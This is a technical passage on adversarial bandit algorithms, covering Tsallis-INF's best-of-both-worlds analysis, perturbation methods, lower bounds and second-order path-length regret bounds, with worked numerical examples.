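The first sum favours arms with low totals. The second, called the regulariser, favours spreading the probability over many arms, and it matters less as $\hat L_i$ grows. Up to constants it is the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, a relative of the ordinary entropy that leads to Exp3. (INF stands for "implicitly normalised forecaster".) The solution is

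$$p_i = \frac{1}{\eta_t^2(\hat L_i+\lambda)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Newton's method finds it in a few steps.

Suppose two arms have estimated total losses of 0 and 100 in round 100, when the learning rate is 0.1. Then $\lambda$ is about 10.04, and arm 2 has a probability of about 0.83%. If the learner draws arm 1 and loses 0.5, that arm's total rises to about 0.5 and the probability of arm 2 barely changes. If it draws arm 2 and loses 0.5, the estimated loss is $0.5/0.0083$, or about 61. Arm 2's total rises to 161, and its probability in the next round falls to 0.35%.

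Exponential weights with the same totals and learning rate would give arm 2 a probability of only about 0.005%. This makes a difference when the opponent changes, because an arm's total rises only when the learner plays it, and the rise is the loss divided by the probability. Suppose arm 2 loses 1 the next time the learner tries it. This adds 121 to its total under Tsallis-INF, but about 22,000 under exponential weights. If arm 1 then starts losing 1 in every round while arm 2 loses nothing, the totals take about 220 rounds to become level in the first case and over 22,000 in the second. (Exponential weights also make such a jump much rarer, so Exp3 still has its $\sqrt T$ guarantee on average.)

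### Why the power is one half

Against a stochastic opponent, the total loss of an arm with gap $\Delta$ exceeds the best arm's by about $\Delta t$ after $t$ rounds. With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the formula gives the arm a probability of roughly $1/(\Delta^2 t)$. Over $T$ rounds that adds up to about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays and a regret of $\ln T/\Delta$, which is the right order. Playing the arm more often would add regret, but the learner needs about this many plays to keep the risk of settling on the wrong arm low enough.

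Zimmert and Seldin also analyse regularisers with other powers. Powers close to 1 behave like exponential weights, and powers close to 0 behave like the logarithm of the probabilities, which other bandit algorithms use. To reach the rate $1/(\Delta^2 t)$ with power $\alpha$, the learner would have to divide each arm's part of the regulariser by $\Delta^{1-2\alpha}$. This requires knowing the gaps unless $\alpha = 1/2$, where the divisor is 1 for every arm.

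### The bound against any adversary

The standard analysis divides the regret into the effect of noise in the estimates and the effect of the regulariser, which keeps the learner from simply playing the arm with the lowest total. For this regulariser, the noise contributes at most about

$$\eta_t\sum_i p_i^{3/2}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell_i^2] \le \eta_t\sum_i p_i^{3/2}\cdot\frac{1}{p_i} = \eta_t\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}$$

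in round $t$. The factor $1/p_i$ comes from importance weighting: an estimate of $\ell_i/p_i$ that occurs with probability $p_i$ has an average square of $\ell_i^2/p_i$. The regulariser contributes a similar amount, so the regret in round $t$ is at most a constant times $\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}$. The sum of the square roots is largest when all the arms have equal probability, and it then equals $\sqrt K$. Adding $1/\sqrt t$ over the rounds gives at most $2\sqrt T$, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. No step assumes anything about how the opponent sets the losses.

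### The self-bounding step with bandit feedback

For a stochastic opponent, the proof needs a sharper version of the same bound that leaves out the best arm, $i^*$:

$$R \le B\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}\sqrt{\frac{p_{i,t}}{t}},$$

where $B$ is a constant. If the best arm stayed in the sum, its probability would be close to 1 and it would contribute about $2\sqrt T$ by itself. Zimmert and Seldin show that its contribution is really proportional to $\sqrt{p_{i^*}}(1-p_{i^*})$. This is at most $1-p_{i^*}$, the total probability of the other arms, and the proof can count it there.

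Bubeck's post gives the rest of the argument in a few lines. Against a stochastic opponent, the regret is also exactly $R = \sum_t\sum_i\Delta_i p_{i,t}$ (with $p_{i,t}$ now standing for its average over runs). For any two positive numbers, the square root of their product is at most half their sum, so

$$B\sqrt{\frac{p_{i,t}}{t}} \le \frac12\left(\Delta_i p_{i,t} + \frac{B^2}{\Delta_i t}\right).$$

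Summing the first term on the right over all arms and rounds gives $R/2$. Moving that to the left leaves

$$R \le B^2\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac1t \le B^2\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\ln T+1}{\Delta_i}.$$

With full information, the bound hardly depended on $T$ because playing a bad arm with probability $p$ added at most $p^2$ to the squared excess losses. With bandit feedback, the corresponding amount is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$, because the learner has to divide by $p$ to estimate losses it rarely sees. When $p$ is 0.0001, $\sqrt{p}$ is 0.01, which is a hundred times as large. The bound therefore includes a term of $1/(\Delta_i t)$ in every round, and the sum of these terms grows as $\ln T$.

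The argument also avoids a problem that weakened earlier results. If the learner plays an arm with probability $1/(\Delta^2 t)$, the standard deviation of its estimated cumulative lead over that arm is about as large as the lead itself, so it can't reliably measure the gap from this estimate. Earlier algorithms explored more to measure the gap, which gave a stochastic regret of order $\log^2 T$ or $\log^3 T$.

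Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, generalize the argument by proving that any algorithm whose regret satisfies the inequality with $B$ has both guarantees. They also reduce the logarithm. In early rounds $1/(\Delta t)$ overstates the regret, which can't exceed a constant times $1/\sqrt t$. With two arms, using the smaller bound in those rounds replaces $\ln T$ with about $\ln(T\Delta^2)$, which is 10.6 instead of 13.8 for a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds.

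The proof assumes a single best arm because it can leave only one arm out of the sum. Zimmert and Seldin suspected that this was only a weakness of the proof, and in their experiments extra copies of the best arm did not worsen performance. Ito confirmed in another 2021 paper that the logarithmic rate holds without this condition.

### What the constants look like

The following bounds are for two arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds:

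| Algorithm | Stochastic opponent | Any oblivious adversary |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 553 | grows linearly with $T$ |
| Exp3, tuned for a million rounds | 1,665 | 1,665 |
| Tsallis-INF | 406 | 5,658 |
| Tsallis-INF with less noisy estimates | 896 | 3,121 |

The less noisy estimates subtract 1/2 from a loss before dividing it by the probability, then add 1/2 back. This keeps the average correct and reduces the noise, so the learner can double its learning rate. The leading term against a stochastic opponent falls from $4\ln T/\Delta$ to $\ln T/\Delta$, which is within a factor of two of the best possible when average losses are near 1/2. The bound of 896 is larger only because it includes a term of $28K\ln T$.

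With two arms, Exp3 has a better worst-case bound than Tsallis-INF. The $\sqrt{\log K}$ factor that Tsallis-INF avoids is less than 1 when $K = 2$. However, Exp3's bound assumes that the learner knows $T$ in advance, which Tsallis-INF doesn't require.

### When the averages move but the gaps stay

The self-bounding step uses the stochastic assumption only to write the regret as $\sum_t\sum_i\Delta_i p_{i,t}$. That formula holds whenever the expected difference in payoff between any two arms is the same in every round, even if their average payoffs rise and fall together. An opponent limited in this way is called a stochastically constrained adversary. Tsallis-INF still has regret of order $\log T$ against such an opponent, even if it changes the common level of the payoffs in response to the learner's past choices.

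Such opponents arise naturally when a learner compares arms in pairs. In one version of this problem, arm $i$ has a hidden quality $u_i$ and beats arm $j$ with probability $(1+u_i-u_j)/2$. One algorithm chooses the first arm of each pair, and another chooses the second. Suppose there are two arms, with qualities 0.8 and 0.6. If the second algorithm picks the better arm, the first wins with probability 0.5 by picking the better arm too, and 0.4 by picking the worse one. If the second picks the worse arm, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. They keep changing as the second algorithm learns, but the gap between the first algorithm's two choices is always 0.1.

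UCB1 can fail here because it compares averages from different periods. Suppose arms 1 and 2 give rewards of 0.125 and 0 for the first 1,000 rounds, and 1 and 0.875 after that. When the rewards change, UCB1 has played arm 1 about 791 times and arm 2 about 209 times, and both indices are about 0.257.

At this stage UCB1 plays arm 2 in about one round in eight. If the payoffs change just before one of those rounds, arm 2 yields 0.875, which raises its average by 0.004 and puts its index ahead, so UCB1 plays it again. After 100 such plays, arm 2's average is 0.28, while arm 1's is still 0.125 because UCB1 hasn't tried it since the change. Arm 1's index rises so slowly that it would be only 0.33 after ten million rounds. UCB1 therefore stays with arm 2 until the payoffs fall again, and receives 0.125 less per round than arm 1 would yield. If the change had come just before a play of arm 1, the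 same feedback would have kept UCB1 on the better arm, but an opponent who knows the algorithm can choose when to make the change.

Tsallis-INF compares estimates of each arm's total loss over all rounds, including rounds in which the learner played another arm. A change in the loss level common to both arms affects both estimates equally on average, so the expected difference between them still grows by 0.125 per round.

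### The experiments

Zimmert and Seldin tested this kind of opponent with various gaps and numbers of arms, in games of ten million rounds. The games alternated between two kinds of phase. In one, the average loss was 0 for the best arm and $\Delta$ for the others. In the other, it was $1-\Delta$ for the best arm and 1 for the others. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before, so by its end it made up about three eighths of the game so far, and a learner that spent it on the wrong arm would have regret proportional to $T$. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

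UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret. The changes made little difference to Tsallis-INF, Exp3 and two other algorithms designed for both kinds of opponent, and Tsallis-INF had the lowest regret. According to Zimmert and Seldin, this was the first evidence that Thompson sampling is vulnerable to adversaries.

In a second set of tests, the best arm had a fixed average loss of $(1-\Delta)/2$ and the others had $(1+\Delta)/2$. Thompson sampling did best, closely followed by Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates. Tsallis-INF with ordinary estimates came third, well ahead of UCB1 and Exp3. The less noisy version did better than the ordinary one even where its proved bound is worse.

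These opponents never make a different arm the best, so the tests don't measure how Tsallis-INF copes with a reversal.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Both of Tsallis-INF's guarantees are for pseudo-regret. By Auer and Chiang's theorem, its regret in an unlucky run can still be nearly linear.

In the earlier example, arm A always pays 0.5, and arm B's average payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.625 after 2,000 of 10,000 rounds. If the estimated totals always equalled their averages, Tsallis-INF would switch to arm B around round 4,000 and finish about 35 behind arm B's total, compared with 812.5 for explore-then-commit. But when arm B improves, arm A's estimated lead averages 250 with a standard deviation of roughly 170, so in a single run the learner could switch more than a thousand rounds earlier or later.

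The logarithmic rate also disappears if the opponent changes the gaps too much. With Tsallis-INF, a corruption budget of $C$ adds regret of order $\sqrt{C\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i}$, which is no better than the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound once $C$ is proportional to $T$. Zimmert and Seldin (2019) claimed an improved guarantee for one such case in *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, the first published version of the work. In that case, the adversary may alter a fixed fraction of the observations but can reduce each gap by at most half. They later found an error in the analysis and now list the question as open.

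### Small losses and fixed-point sampling

Tsallis-INF's worst-case bound stays at $\sqrt{KT}$ even if the best arm hardly ever loses. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore showed in 2016 that no first-order bound can improve on the order of $\sqrt{KL^*}$, where $L^*$ is the best arm's expected total loss, but the bounds for all practical algorithms had an extra logarithmic factor. Zhang removed this factor in *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously* (October 2026), with an algorithm that also has the $\log T$ rate against stochastic opponents.

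The noise term in Tsallis-INF's analysis can be much larger than the learner's loss. Suppose that in some round arm $i$ has loss 1, every other arm has loss 0, and the learner plays arm $i$ with probability 0.0001. The learner's expected loss is 0.0001, but the noise term is proportional to the square root of 0.0001, which is 0.01. The total loss therefore doesn't give a useful bound on the noise.

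Zhang keeps Tsallis-INF's formula but treats its result, $x$, as a starting point for the probabilities $q$ that the learner actually uses:

1. Compute $x$ with the learning rate $\eta = 1/\sqrt{K + \text{the learner's losses so far}}$.
2. Set $\rho_i = 2\eta\sqrt{x_i}$ and
$$q_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{x_i}{Z} - 2\rho_i\right\},$$
where $Z$ is the number that makes the $q_i$ add up to 1.
3. Draw an arm from $q$. If it is arm $i$, estimate its loss as $\ell_i/(q_i+\rho_i)$.

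Rearranging the condition on $Z$ gives an equation with $Z$ on both sides, which is why the method is called fixed-point sampling. The learner can solve the equation by repeatedly halving an interval. Adding $\rho_i$ to the denominator makes the estimates slightly too low on average but prevents very large ones.

In the example with totals of 0 and 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, $x$ gives arm 2 a probability of 0.83%. $Z$ is about 0.71, and $q$ gives arm 2 a probability of exactly zero. Ignoring arm 2 is safe as long as arm 1 loses nothing, because no other arm could do better. If arm 1 starts to lose, its total rises and the learning rate falls. Both changes eventually make arm 2's probability positive again, so the learner explores in response to losses rather than because time passes.

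Zhang shows that the low estimates and the noise together add at most $1-Z$ times the learner's expected loss in each round, and that $1-Z$ is at most $4\eta\sqrt K$. Since the learner's total loss is $L^*+R$, the regret satisfies

$$R \le c\sqrt{K(K+L^*+R)}$$

for some constant $c$. This is again a bound on regret in terms of itself, and solving it gives a regret of order $\sqrt{KL^*}+K$. With two arms, a million rounds and a best arm that loses 100 in total, that is about 16 without constants, compared with 1,414 for $\sqrt{KT}$.

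The second theorem gives regret of order $\sum_i\log T/\Delta_i$ against a stochastic opponent with a single best arm. Its proof isn't designed to give small constants, and the factor in front of the sum is $2\times34^2 = 2{,}312$. With two arms and a gap of 0.2, the bound for a million rounds is about 160,000, which is more than the 100,000 a learner would lose by tossing a coin each round. The results are again for pseudo-regret, and Zhang leaves guarantees for single runs to future work.

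### Adding noise instead of solving for probabilities

A learner can get similar behaviour without calculating any probabilities. In follow-the-perturbed-leader, the learner draws a random bonus $r_i$ for each arm and plays the arm with the lowest $\hat L_i - r_i/\eta$. The distribution of the bonuses determines how quickly the learner stops playing bad arms. Gumbel bonuses, which have an exponential tail, reproduce exponential weights exactly. To behave like Tsallis-INF, the learner needs large bonuses to be more common, as in a Pareto distribution where a bonus exceeds $z$ with probability $1/(1+z)^2$. With these Pareto bonuses, totals of 0 and 100, and $\eta = 0.1$, the learner plays arm 2 about 0.73% of the time, close to Tsallis-INF's 0.83%.

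To estimate the loss, the learner still needs the probability of the arm it played. It can redraw the bonuses until the same arm wins again and count the draws. On average, the number of draws is one over that probability.

Perturbation can't reproduce Tsallis-INF exactly when there are four or more arms, so researchers have to prove perturbation's guarantees separately. *Revisiting Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader with Unbounded Perturbations in Bandit Problems* (Lee, Ito and colleagues, 2025) extends these guarantees to bonuses that can also be negative, provided that large negative values are much rarer than large positive ones. If both are equally common, the guarantees hold for two arms, but the usual proof no longer works for three or more. It is unknown whether the algorithm also fails in that case.

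Learning rates that adapt to the probabilities are harder to use with perturbation, because the learner doesn't know the probabilities. *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (Lee, Honda and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a simple upper limit. For an arm whose total is the $k$th lowest and is $G$ above the lowest, the limit is the smaller of $1/(1+\eta G)^\alpha$ and $1/k$, where $\alpha$ is the power in the Pareto distribution. This gives both guarantees for every $\alpha$ above 1, whereas earlier proofs for this kind of noise required $\alpha = 2$.

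The drawback is a weaker bound against stochastic opponents, with $K/\Delta_{\min}$ in place of the sum of $1/\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With ten arms, one gap of 0.1 and eight gaps of 0.5, this raises the factor multiplying $\log T$ from 26 to 100. The bound is weaker because the limits can add up to much more than 1. When ten arms are tied, each has a true probability of 0.1, but the limits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which add up to about 2.9.

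## Second-order regret bounds when only the chosen payoff is seen

With full information, regret can grow with a sum of squared excess losses instead of $T$. A bandit learner can't compute most of those squares because they depend on losses it didn't see.

Importance-weighted loss estimates are right on average, but their squares are far too large. If the learner plays an arm with probability 0.01 and the arm's loss is 0.5, the square of the estimate averages 25, while the true square is 0.25. This happens even if every arm's loss is exactly 0.5 and all the excess losses are therefore zero.

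### What one payoff per round rules out

Part of this difficulty is unavoidable, as Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, prove. They consider two guarantees that hold with full information:

- If the arms' losses in each round are within $\rho$ of one another, regret is at most about $2\rho\sqrt{T\ln K}$, even if the learner doesn't know $\rho$.
- If the same arm is best in every round, regret is of order $\ln K$, however long the game lasts.

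Neither is possible with bandit feedback. For every algorithm there is a table of losses with both properties on which the expected regret is at least $\sqrt{T(K-1)}/504$, and a more direct argument improves this to about $\sqrt{TK}/30$. With ten arms, a million rounds and $\rho = 0.01$, the full-information bound is about 30, while no bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below about 105. Reducing $\rho$ doesn't help until it is of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, when even the worst possible play loses little.

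In the proof, all arms share a random base loss, drawn each round with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 0.21. Most arms lose exactly this amount, arm 1 loses $\Delta$ less, and one hidden arm may lose $2\Delta$ less. With full information, the learner can subtract one arm's loss from another's to cancel the shared noise, so a single round usually shows which arm is best. A bandit learner sees only the chosen arm's loss, which includes the noise. If $\Delta$ is 0.001, the bandit learner needs about 22,500 plays of an arm for each nat of evidence on whether that arm is the hidden one. The difficulty comes from the limited feedback, since the opponent here is stochastic.

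The same construction limits how well a learner can control its regret on unlucky runs. As the failure probability $\delta$ shrinks, Exp3.P's bound grows only like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$, but the user has to choose $\delta$ in advance. An algorithm that instead has expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ against every opponent will, for small $\delta$, reach regret of order $\sqrt{KT}\log(1/\delta)$ on some table with probability at least $\delta/2$. At $\delta = 0.001$, $\log(1/\delta)$ is 6.9 and its square root is 2.6.

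### One extra observation per round

The shared noise would cancel if the learner saw two arms in the same round. Thune and Seldin (2018), in *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice*, show that this is enough to restore the first guarantee. Their learner plays one arm, then observes the loss of a second arm, picked uniformly from the rest, without incurring it. It estimates how much worse the second arm is than the first as $K-1$ times the observed difference, and uses zero for every other arm. These estimates are correct on average and never exceed $(K-1)\rho$.

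The learner plays arm $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\eta D_i-\eta^2S_i}$, where $D_i$ is the sum of the arm's estimates and $S_i$ is the sum of their squares. Squint averages the same kind of weight over learning rates. Against an oblivious adversary, the regret is of order $\rho\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ plus a term that grows like $T^{1/4}$, and no algorithm with two observations per round can do better than $0.02\rho\sqrt{KT}$. With ten arms, a million rounds and $\rho = 0.01$, the main term is about 48, ignoring constants, compared with 3,162 for $\sqrt{KT}$.

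Against a stochastic opponent, the regret doesn't grow with $T$, because the second observation lets the learner check bad arms without playing them. But with ten arms and gaps of 0.2, the proved constant is about 390,000, which is more regret than random play would build up in two million rounds.

Other kinds of extra information also allow regret that depends on $\rho$. Cesa-Bianchi and Shamir (2017), in *Bandit Regret Scaling with the Effective Loss Range*, obtain such regret when the learner has rough estimates of the losses or knows the loss of one arm in advance.

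### Quadratic variation and path length

With ordinary bandit feedback, researchers have instead looked for bounds that depend on how much the losses vary over time. Three measures are common. Let $\mu_i$ be arm $i$'s average loss over the whole game. The quadratic variation is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^K\sum_{t=1}^T(\ell_{i,t}-\mu_i)^2,$$

and the first-order and second-order path lengths are

$$P = \sum_{t=2}^T\max_i|\ell_{i,t}-\ell_{i,t-1}|, \qquad Q = \sum_{t=2}^T\max_i(\ell_{i,t}-\ell_{i,t-1})^2.$$

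Here are their values for three opponents, with two arms and a million rounds. In the slow drift, arm 1's loss rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while arm 2's falls from 0.7 to 0.1. With the coin flips, each arm's loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Opponent | $W$ | $P$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow drift | 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.0000004 |
| Fair coin flips | 500,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 |

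The losses drift far from their average but change very little from one round to the next, so they have a high quadratic variation and almost no path length. $Q$ can't be large when $W$ is small, because two consecutive losses can't differ by more than the sum of their distances from the average, which keeps $Q$ at or below $4W$.

All three measures are of order $T$ for coin flips, so bounds of this kind don't give low regret against a stochastic opponent unless its losses have little noise. In the running game, where the opponent plays column A with probability 0.75, $Q$ is about 135,000 over a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, $\sqrt{KQ}$ is 520, whereas $\ln T/\Delta$ is 69.

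In 2009, Hazan and Kale gave the first bandit regret bound in terms of the quadratic variation $W$, which for an oblivious adversary is of order $K^2\sqrt{W\ln T}$ plus lower-order terms. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that no algorithm that knows only $W$ can guarantee regret below $\sqrt W/25$, and they conjecture that the upper bound is the loose one. With ten arms and a million rounds, the two rates differ by a factor of about 370, ignoring constants.

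### Predicting the next loss

Wei and Luo (2018), in *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits*, reduce the noise in the estimates by predicting the losses. Before each round, the learner makes a prediction $m_{i,t}$ for every arm. It then uses importance weighting only for the error in the prediction:

$$\hat\ell_{i,t} = m_{i,t} + \begin{cases}(\ell_{i,t}-m_{i,t})/p_{i,t} & \text{if } I_t = i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

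Suppose an arm is chosen with probability 0.01 and has a predicted loss of 0.5 and a true loss of 0.52. The new estimate is 2.5 when the arm is chosen and 0.5 otherwise, while the ordinary estimate is 52 when the arm is chosen and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.52, but the new estimate's variance is 676 times smaller.

The algorithm is optimistic mirror descent. It keeps a set of base probabilities $q$ and does the following in each round:

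1. Move from $q$ towards the arms with low predicted losses, and draw an arm from the resulting probabilities $p$.
2. Observe the arm's loss and calculate the estimates $\hat\ell_i$.
3. Move $q$ towards the arms with low estimated losses.

Each move minimises the expected predicted or estimated loss plus a penalty for moving away from $q$. With the log-barrier regulariser, which is the sum of $\ln(1/p_i)$, the penalty is

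$$D(p,q) = \frac1\eta\sum_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1-\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right).$$

The penalty for changing a probability depends only on the ratio between its old and new values. Halving a probability of 0.01 has the same penalty as halving a probability of 0.5, so the learner changes small probabilities cautiously.

The log-barrier matters because it limits the effect of noise on rarely played arms. In the analysis of Tsallis-INF, noise contributed about $p_i^{3/2}\cdot(1/p_i) = \sqrt{p_i}$ for each arm. Here the factor $p_i^{3/2}$ becomes $p_i^2$, and the contribution is $p_i(\ell_{i,t}-m_{i,t})^2$. Added up over the arms, this is the average squared error on the arm the learner actually plays. The regret is therefore at most of order

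$$\frac{K\ln T}{\eta} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T(\ell_{I_t,t}-m_{I_t,t})^2\right].$$

The first term is larger than Exp3's $\ln K/\eta$, because the penalty makes an arm's probability approach zero slowly. In exchange, the second term hardly grows while the predictions are good.

If the learner uses each arm's average loss so far to predict its next loss, it gets regret of order $\sqrt{KW^*}$ up to logarithms, where $W^*$ is the part of $W$ that comes from the best arm. Since $W^*\le W$, this improves Hazan and Kale's factor of $K^2$ to $\sqrt K$. The learner must explore at random in some rounds to estimate the averages, add a correction to the estimated losses, and set its learning rate using $W^*$, which it doesn't know.

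If the learner predicts that each arm will repeat its last observed loss, the regret depends on path length. Wei and Luo could prove this only for the first-order path length, which sums absolute changes rather than squared ones, because the last observation may be old. If an arm's loss drifts by 0.01 per round for 100 rounds while the learner plays other arms, the prediction error and its square are both 1. The absolute changes add up to 1, enough to bound the squared error, but the squared changes add up to only 0.01. The resulting regret bound is of order $\sqrt{KP_{\text{sum}}}$ up to logarithms, where $P_{\text{sum}}$ is the sum of the absolute changes of all the arms.

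One application is to games in which both players learn. If each player changes its strategy slowly, the path length of the other's payoffs stays small. When both use this algorithm in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium at a rate of $T^{-3/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$.

### An adaptive adversary with a short path

Bubeck, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Path-length Regret Bounds for Bandits*, prove that $\sqrt{KP_{\text{sum}}}$ is the best possible rate in terms of $P_{\text{sum}}$ against adaptive adversaries. Their opponent keeps each arm's loss fixed until the learner plays that arm, then draws a new one at random. The learner sees each draw exactly once, so its data look the same as if a stochastic opponent had redrawn every loss in every round. Its regret is also the same, of order $\sqrt{KT}$. But only one arm's loss changes at a time, so $P_{\text{sum}}$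 is at most about $T$ instead of $KT$.

An oblivious adversary can't do this, because it doesn't know when the learner will play each arm. Against such an adversary, a second algorithm by Bubeck and colleagues has regret of order $K^{1/3}P_{\text{sum}}^{1/3}T^{1/6}+K^2$, up to logarithms. With ten arms, a million rounds and $P_{\text{sum}} = T$, the main term is about 2,150, compared with 3,160 for the adaptive adversary. Few online learning problems have such a provable difference between the two adversaries.

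Using the largest change in each round instead of the sum avoids the problem. The main algorithm of Bubeck and colleagues has regret of order $\sqrt{KP\ln T}+K\ln T$, even against adaptive adversaries.

### Favouring the last arm played

The algorithm uses a very simple prediction: every arm will lose whatever the learner lost in the previous round. Let $c_t$ be the learner's loss in round $t$. The learner keeps base probabilities $x_t$, plays from slightly different probabilities $p_t$, and does the following:

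1. Draw arm $I_t$ from $p_t$ and observe $c_t$.
2. Estimate every arm's loss as $c_{t-1}$, and add $(c_t-c_{t-1})/p_{I_t,t}$ for the arm it played.
3. Use these estimates to update $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ by mirror descent with the log-barrier.
4. Set $\lambda = 8\eta(1-c_t)$, add $\lambda$ to the probability of the arm it just played, and divide all the probabilities by $1+\lambda$. The result is $p_{t+1}$.

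For example, let $\eta$ be 0.005. If the learner has just played arm 2 and lost 0.3, then $\lambda = 0.028$, and a base probability of 10% for arm 2 becomes about 12.5%. If the learner had lost 1, it wouldn't favour arm 2 at all.

The last step compensates for a weakness in the prediction. If the learner plays the same arm twice in a row, its prediction error is the change in that arm's loss, which the path length includes. If it switches arms, the error also includes the difference between the arms. Suppose the losses are always 0.2 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, and the learner currently plays each with probability 1/2. The path length is zero, but the prediction is wrong by 0.4 in half the rounds. The average squared error is 0.08, and the resulting noise can increase the regret by as much as $0.048\eta$ per round.

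The extra probability on the last arm played more than makes up for this. After the learner plays arm 1, $\lambda$ is $6.4\eta$, and favouring arm 1 lowers its expected loss by about $1.28\eta$. After it plays arm 2, $\lambda$ is $3.2\eta$, and favouring arm 2 raises its expected loss by about $0.64\eta$. On average, the learner's expected loss falls by $0.32\eta$ per round, over six times as much as the noise can add.

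### From first-order to second-order path length

Bubeck and colleagues used this saving to cancel the noise, but their proof left a term of $8\eta P$, so their bound is first-order. They asked whether a bound in terms of $Q$ was possible. In August 2026, Zhang's *Toward Optimal Second-Order Path-Length Guarantee for Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* answered yes for oblivious adversaries, using the same algorithm with a learning rate based on $Q$.

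Let $r_t = c_t-c_{t-1}$ be the change in the learner's loss, and let $v_t$ be the change in the loss of the arm that it played in round $t-1$. Zhang shows that favouring the last arm changes the learner's total expected loss by exactly

$$4\eta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t v_t^2 - 4\eta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t r_t^2 + 8\eta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\sum_i\varphi(\ell_{i,t})(p_{i,t-1}-p_{i,t}),$$

where $\varphi(z) = z-z^2/2$. The first sum is at most $Q$, and the second is the saving.

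Most of the third term cancels over time, though it would be hard to control if we took absolute values. If the losses never change, only the first and last rounds contribute to the sum, and their contribution is at most a small constant, however much the probabilities move. If the losses do change, the sum also includes products of changes in losses and changes in probabilities, both of which are small.

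The last step is to compare the terms that contain $\sum r_t^2$. The noise contributes at most 0.6 times $\eta\,\mathbb{E}\sum r_t^2$ and the third term at most 1.2 times, while the saving is 4 times. What remains gives regret of order

$$\frac{K\log(KT)}{\eta}+\eta Q+1.$$

With the best learning rate, this becomes

$$\sqrt{K(1+Q)\log(KT)}+K\log(KT).$$

The improvement is large when the losses change often by small amounts. Suppose there are two arms and the largest change is 0.001 in each of a million rounds. Then $P$ is 1,000 and $Q$ is 1. Ignoring constants, the first-order bound is about 194 and the second-order bound is about 37.

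The proof requires a learning rate of at most 1/162, though, which makes the first term at least 2,100 in a game of this length, even if the losses never change. Exp3's bound is 1,665. The new bound therefore improves the rate, but it is smaller than Exp3's only in games of about two million rounds or more.

In the lower-bound construction, the adversary plays the hardest known sequence of zeros and ones for the first $q$ rounds and gives every arm a loss of zero afterwards. $Q$ is then at most $q$ and the regret is of order $\sqrt{Kq}$, so no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{KQ}$. The upper bound matches this up to logarithmic factors and the separate $K\log(KT)$ term.

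### When the learner doesn't know the path length

The best learning rate depends on $Q$, which a bandit learner can't observe. But the learner does see the change in an arm's payoff whenever it plays that arm twice in a row. Dividing the square of that change by the probability of repeating the arm gives an unbiased estimate of $v_t^2$.

This estimate could be very large if the probability of repeating the arm were tiny, which can happen after a loss of 1. Zhang therefore changes $\lambda$ to $8\eta(2-c_t)$, so that the learner always slightly favours the last arm. When the sum of the estimates passes a threshold, the learner halves its learning rate, quadruples the threshold and restarts. The losses of a rarely played arm can change a lot without causing many restarts, since only the arms the learner plays enter the sum.

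Not knowing $Q$ multiplies the main term by $\sqrt{\log T}$, or about 3.7 for a million rounds. Whether this factor is necessary is an open question. The constants weaken the bound much more. The learning rate starts at 0.00001, and with two arms the first term in the proof exceeds the largest possible regret in games shorter than about 260 million rounds. The first restart can't come before round four billion.

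### Which opponents these bounds cover

The cancellation in Zhang's proof requires the losses in round $t$ to be independent of the arm the learner played in round $t-1$. An adaptive adversary can violate this condition by raising the loss of that arm, which is the one the algorithm favours. It is an open question whether any algorithm has a second-order path-length bound against adaptive adversaries, so the learner has only the first-order bound against them.

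Path-length bounds also offer little protection against an oblivious adversary that imitates a random source. In the example where arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B's average payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.625, arm B pays 0 or 1 at random. Its payoff therefore changes in nearly half the rounds, and $Q$ is about $0.47\,T$ whether or not the average ever rises. This noise makes the bound no better than the worst case. If arm B instead paid exactly its average in every round, its payoff would change only once, $Q$ would be 0.0625, and the bound would be almost the same as for an opponent that never changed.

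### Combining variance bounds with the $\log T$ rate

The same family of algorithms can also get low regret against noisy stochastic opponents. Wei and Luo show that mirror descent with the log-barrier and no useful predictions has regret of order $\sqrt{KL^*\ln T}+K\ln T$ against an oblivious adversary, where $L^*$ is the best arm's total loss. The October 2026 algorithm with fixed-point sampling later removed the logarithm from the main term. Wei and Luo's algorithm also has regret of order $K\ln T/\Delta$ if one arm's expected loss, given everything that came before, is lower than every other arm's by at least $\Delta$ in each round. The losses needn't be independent or keep the same distribution.

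Both results follow from a single second-order bound, by a self-bounding argument like the one for excess losses with full information. The learner only has to halve its learning rate and restart when an observable sum of squares becomes too large.

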